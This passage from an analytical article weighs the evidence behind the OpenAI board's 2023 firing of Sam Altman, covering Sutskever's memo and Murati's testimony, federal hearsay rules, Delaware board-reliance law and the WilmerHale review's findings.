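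Her silence is a reason to be careful with her account of her own motives, but less of a reason to doubt her account of what Altman and Kwon said, since she gave that account under oath and Kwon could contradict it.

Her sworn evidence also does not cover everything she gave Sutskever. Neither Field nor Peters reports any testimony from her about what Lightcap told her about Y Combinator, or about why Brockman left Stripe. She had not worked at either company, so even if she stood by both stories, she could not confirm them from her own knowledge.

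## Was the case for firing Altman hearsay?

Murati could not have confirmed everything she told Sutskever, and he did not check it. Critics of the firing based their argument on those two facts. Decrypt, a technology news site, wrote of unverified claims from one source. *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI deposition* (2025), a post on a personal blog, quotes Sutskever's remark that second-hand knowledge is an invitation to investigate further, and adds, "No further investigation happened."

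The blog goes further than the testimony, since Sutskever said only that he did not know whether anyone had followed up his suggestions. But its argument is serious even without that detail. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so he was unlikely to read Murati's material sceptically. The other directors had the names of people who could confirm or deny parts of it, and they voted without hearing Altman's side. If Murati had misunderstood an episode, or resented Altman, the directors were unlikely to discover it through that process.

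Even Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*).

OpenAI responded to the transcript by saying that the independent review of the firing had already examined the claims. This is hard to assess because OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

### What hearsay means in court

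In everyday speech, hearsay is anything a person knows only from someone else, and much of the memo fits that description. Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines hearsay more narrowly, as a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove the statement is true. Whether a document is hearsay can therefore depend on what a party uses it to prove.

If Musk's lawyers had offered the memo to show what Sutskever told the directors before they voted, it would not have been hearsay, because it could explain their loss of confidence whether or not it was accurate. If the lawyers had offered it to prove that Altman lied to Murati, its accuracy would have mattered, and OpenAI could have objected to it as hearsay.

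That objection might still have failed. Under Rule 801, a party's own statement is not hearsay when the other side uses it against that party. Nor is a statement by a party's employee about a matter within their job, if they made it while employed there. Altman, Brockman and OpenAI were defendants, so Musk could have used the texts between Altman and Brockman against the men who wrote them. He could also have argued that what Sutskever and Murati wrote about their chief executive in 2023 was admissible against OpenAI, though using it against Altman personally would have been harder.

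When one statement repeats another, each needs its own justification. A court would be more likely to reject Lightcap's account of Altman's time at Y Combinator than Kwon's view of whether a model needed a safety review, because only Kwon's statement was part of his work at OpenAI.

Before the trial, Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled on hearsay in other documents. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), dated 25 March, granted OpenAI's request to exclude the Wall Street Journal article about the firing, because no witness at the trial had written it. She also excluded the parts of McCauley's deposition that quoted the article, which she called a "backdoor". She allowed questions about an Economist article that Toner and McCauley had written.

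Musk's lawyers objected to the WilmerHale review, partly on hearsay grounds, and largely won. Gonzalez Rogers let witnesses say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, but not that the company had relied on an independent investigation by a prominent firm. She did not want a "mini-trial" on the investigation. She also saw no basis for admitting the press release about its results or a social media post by Murati. OpenAI therefore could not give the jury the answer it had given about the transcript.

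None of the motions in that order concerned the memo. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Sutskever's trial testimony about it but does not say whether the jurors received the memo itself.

Musk's lawyers needed the memo less by then, because the people behind it were testifying themselves. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that the lawyers cited testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner when cross-examining Altman. He rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest.

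### What a board may rely on

The rules of evidence don't apply to boards, so directors may dismiss a chief executive on evidence that no judge would admit. They could rarely dismiss one if they had to rely only on admissible evidence.

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, but the protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, after a short oral presentation by the chief executive. The court said a report deserves "good faith, not blind, reliance", and it faulted the directors for not asking how the chief executive had arrived at the price.

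A board has more freedom to replace a chief executive it distrusts than to sell the company in an afternoon, but the case is still a useful guide to what the directors should have done with the memo. It came from the chief scientist and drew on material from the chief technology officer, so they had good reason to take it seriously. They also had good reason to ask him how he knew each thing in it.

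The directors could apparently see from the memo where the Y Combinator story came from. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Eddy points out that the memo mentions Murati's conversation with Lightcap. Sutskever had not presented a third-hand story as something he knew himself, so the directors could give it less weight.

Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on nonprofit boards, whom they paid $1,500 an hour. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he testified that a board may fire a chief executive who is not advancing the nonprofit's mission. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. Murati's testimony contradicts the claim that Altman released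 the model without a review, but supports the claim that he falsely said it did not need one.

### Two of the memo's claims compared

The story about Altman's exit from Y Combinator passed from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever before it reached the rest of the board. Public accounts of that exit have since conflicted. The Washington Post reported in November 2023, days after OpenAI fired Altman, that Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham had flown from Britain to San Francisco to dismiss him from Y Combinator.

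Graham disputed this in a post on X in May 2024. He wrote that Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI. When OpenAI announced a for-profit arm with Altman as its chief executive, Y Combinator's leaders told him that if he was going to work at OpenAI full-time, they should find someone else to run Y Combinator, and he agreed. Graham said they had wanted Altman to choose between the two, not to leave.

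Even in Graham's version, Y Combinator prompted the change, so the memo's claim that Altman was "pushed out" has some basis. But Graham doesn't mention chaos or setting people against each other, the allegations that made the story relevant to OpenAI, and the directors could have asked him about them in 2023.

The story about GPT-4 Turbo is much stronger, because Murati was a direct witness and has repeated it under oath. The directors also saw records of it. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes deposition extracts in which McCauley, when asked about Altman's alleged misrepresentation of the legal department's view, said "we saw screenshots to that effect".

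Screenshots are records, but Murati chose which ones to hand over and Sutskever chose which to include. The messages just before or after a screenshot can change its meaning, so a careful director would have asked to see the rest of the exchange.

The memo had more than one source for the broader charge that Altman told people different things. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes Murati's concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Sutskever described the same habit from his own dealings with Altman over Jakub Pachocki. Murati and Sutskever may have influenced each other, but they described different events.

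### What the directors knew without the memo

The critics would be largely right if the memo had been the directors' whole case. McCauley's deposition suggests it was not. A lawyer took her through six matters, and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision or added to the board's concerns:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He said that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
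- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without a joint safety board review.
- He did not tell the board about ChatGPT before its release.
- He claimed that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He misrepresented the legal department's view of GPT-4 Turbo.

The lawyer supplied the wording and McCauley mostly answered yes, so we can't tell how she would have ranked the items on the list. But she mentioned screenshots only for the last item, and the list includes neither Y Combinator nor Stripe. At Sutskever's deposition, his lawyer had objected that Eddy was asking about "granular details of examples" when the reasons for the termination were already clear. The objection served her client's interests, but McCauley's answers support it.

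The directors knew without Murati's account that Altman had not informed them about ChatGPT. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the whole board had expressed extreme concern. Zilis has had a romantic relationship with Musk, which is a reason for some caution about her evidence, but here she agrees with Toner.

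According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman also told the board directly in winter 2022 that the safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

D'Angelo helped uncover the dispute over OpenAI's $175 million startup fund. At a dinner, other founders and investors had asked him about the fund's structure and possible conflicts of interest. He emailed the board and some executives, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned the fund. Toner testified that this worried them because Altman was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in OpenAI, and because he had not told them about his ownership.

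Altman told the jury that he had held the position temporarily and never received any money from the fund, according to Lopatto (2026). If so, he did not profit from the position, but Toner's complaint was that he had failed to disclose it.

In April 2023, Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that D'Angelo seemed to need to step down. D'Angelo's company sold a product that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner testified that the directors had already agreed to draw the line at companies that trained advanced models of their own, which D'Angelo's company did not do.

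Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI. Toner said Altman agreed to raise this with D'Angelo, but that she later found out he had not really tried. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. Her view of their motives is an inference, but the directors received the emails themselves.

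The directors had their own reasons to distrust Altman, but they might not have fired him in November 2023 without Sutskever and Murati. ChatGPT had been out for almost a year by then. In an interview reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), Toner said the board took so long because Altman could always come up with an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident.

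She testified that the process leading to the firing started when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns. According to Field, she said that his concerns and Murati's materially advanced the board's own concerns, and that Murati's conversations with the directors were "a significant factor" in the decision.

Those conversations gave the directors a chance to question Murati themselves, which critics leave out when they describe a board relying on Sutskever's paperwork. But hearing her account from both her and Sutskever did not give the directors a second source. Where she was the only source for a claim, they still needed to speak to someone else.

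### What the WilmerHale review found

OpenAI said in a summary of the WilmerHale review, published on 8 March 2024, that the firm had examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. Sutskever testified that he was interviewed but was too removed from the process to judge its integrity.

According to the summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm attributed the firing to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. The company's own investigation also supports the critics on process, because it found that the directors had moved quickly, "without a full inquiry", and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

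The statement about product safety seems to conflict with McCauley's list, half of which concerns safety reviews. Both can be true if the directors were mainly upset that Altman had misinformed them about the reviews, and less worried that a particular model was dangerous. McCauley told the court that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

OpenAI never published the review's full findings. The summary does not mention the memo, so it does not show which of Sutskever's claims the lawyers tested or whether they believed Murati. Zilis testified that her greatest concern after the firing was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. The summary does not say that the claims were false, though OpenAI may well be right that the review examined them.

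Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the two directors who oversaw the review. But McCauley was worried about Taylor, whom Altman had earlier proposed for the board. She recalled that Taylor had told D'Angelo he had known Altman for a long time and had many connections to him.

### The case that the transcript supports the board

Some readers drew the opposite conclusion from Sutskever's testimony. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* argues that the firing was mainly about lying and management, not AI safety. One commenter on the post says the board's original phrase, "not consistently candid", turned out to be the real reason.

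They are probably right about the motive, because Sutskever believed the memo's charge of lying and had told the directors so before they acted. Whether Murati's stories were true doesn't affect that conclusion, but it does matter for Mowshowitz's further claim that Altman has a severe "lying and manipulation problem". The testimony supports that claim better in some episodes than in others. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said Altman was "no more flawed than anyone" and called what people were willing to believe about him "tawdry".

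Mowshowitz also quotes Daniel Eth, who thought Sutskever and Murati overwhelmingly led the firing. Eth was answering people who blame it on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. His point answers them well, but it also helps the memo's critics, because the more those two were responsible for the firing, the more it depended on Murati's accounts.

Mowshowitz says another cause was that Altman lied to try to get Toner off the board. Toner said in 2024 that after she published her article praising Anthropic, Altman lied to other directors to push her out, when the board was "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him. This is the fifth item on McCauley's list. The directors could check it among themselves, since McCauley knew whether she had said that Toner should go.
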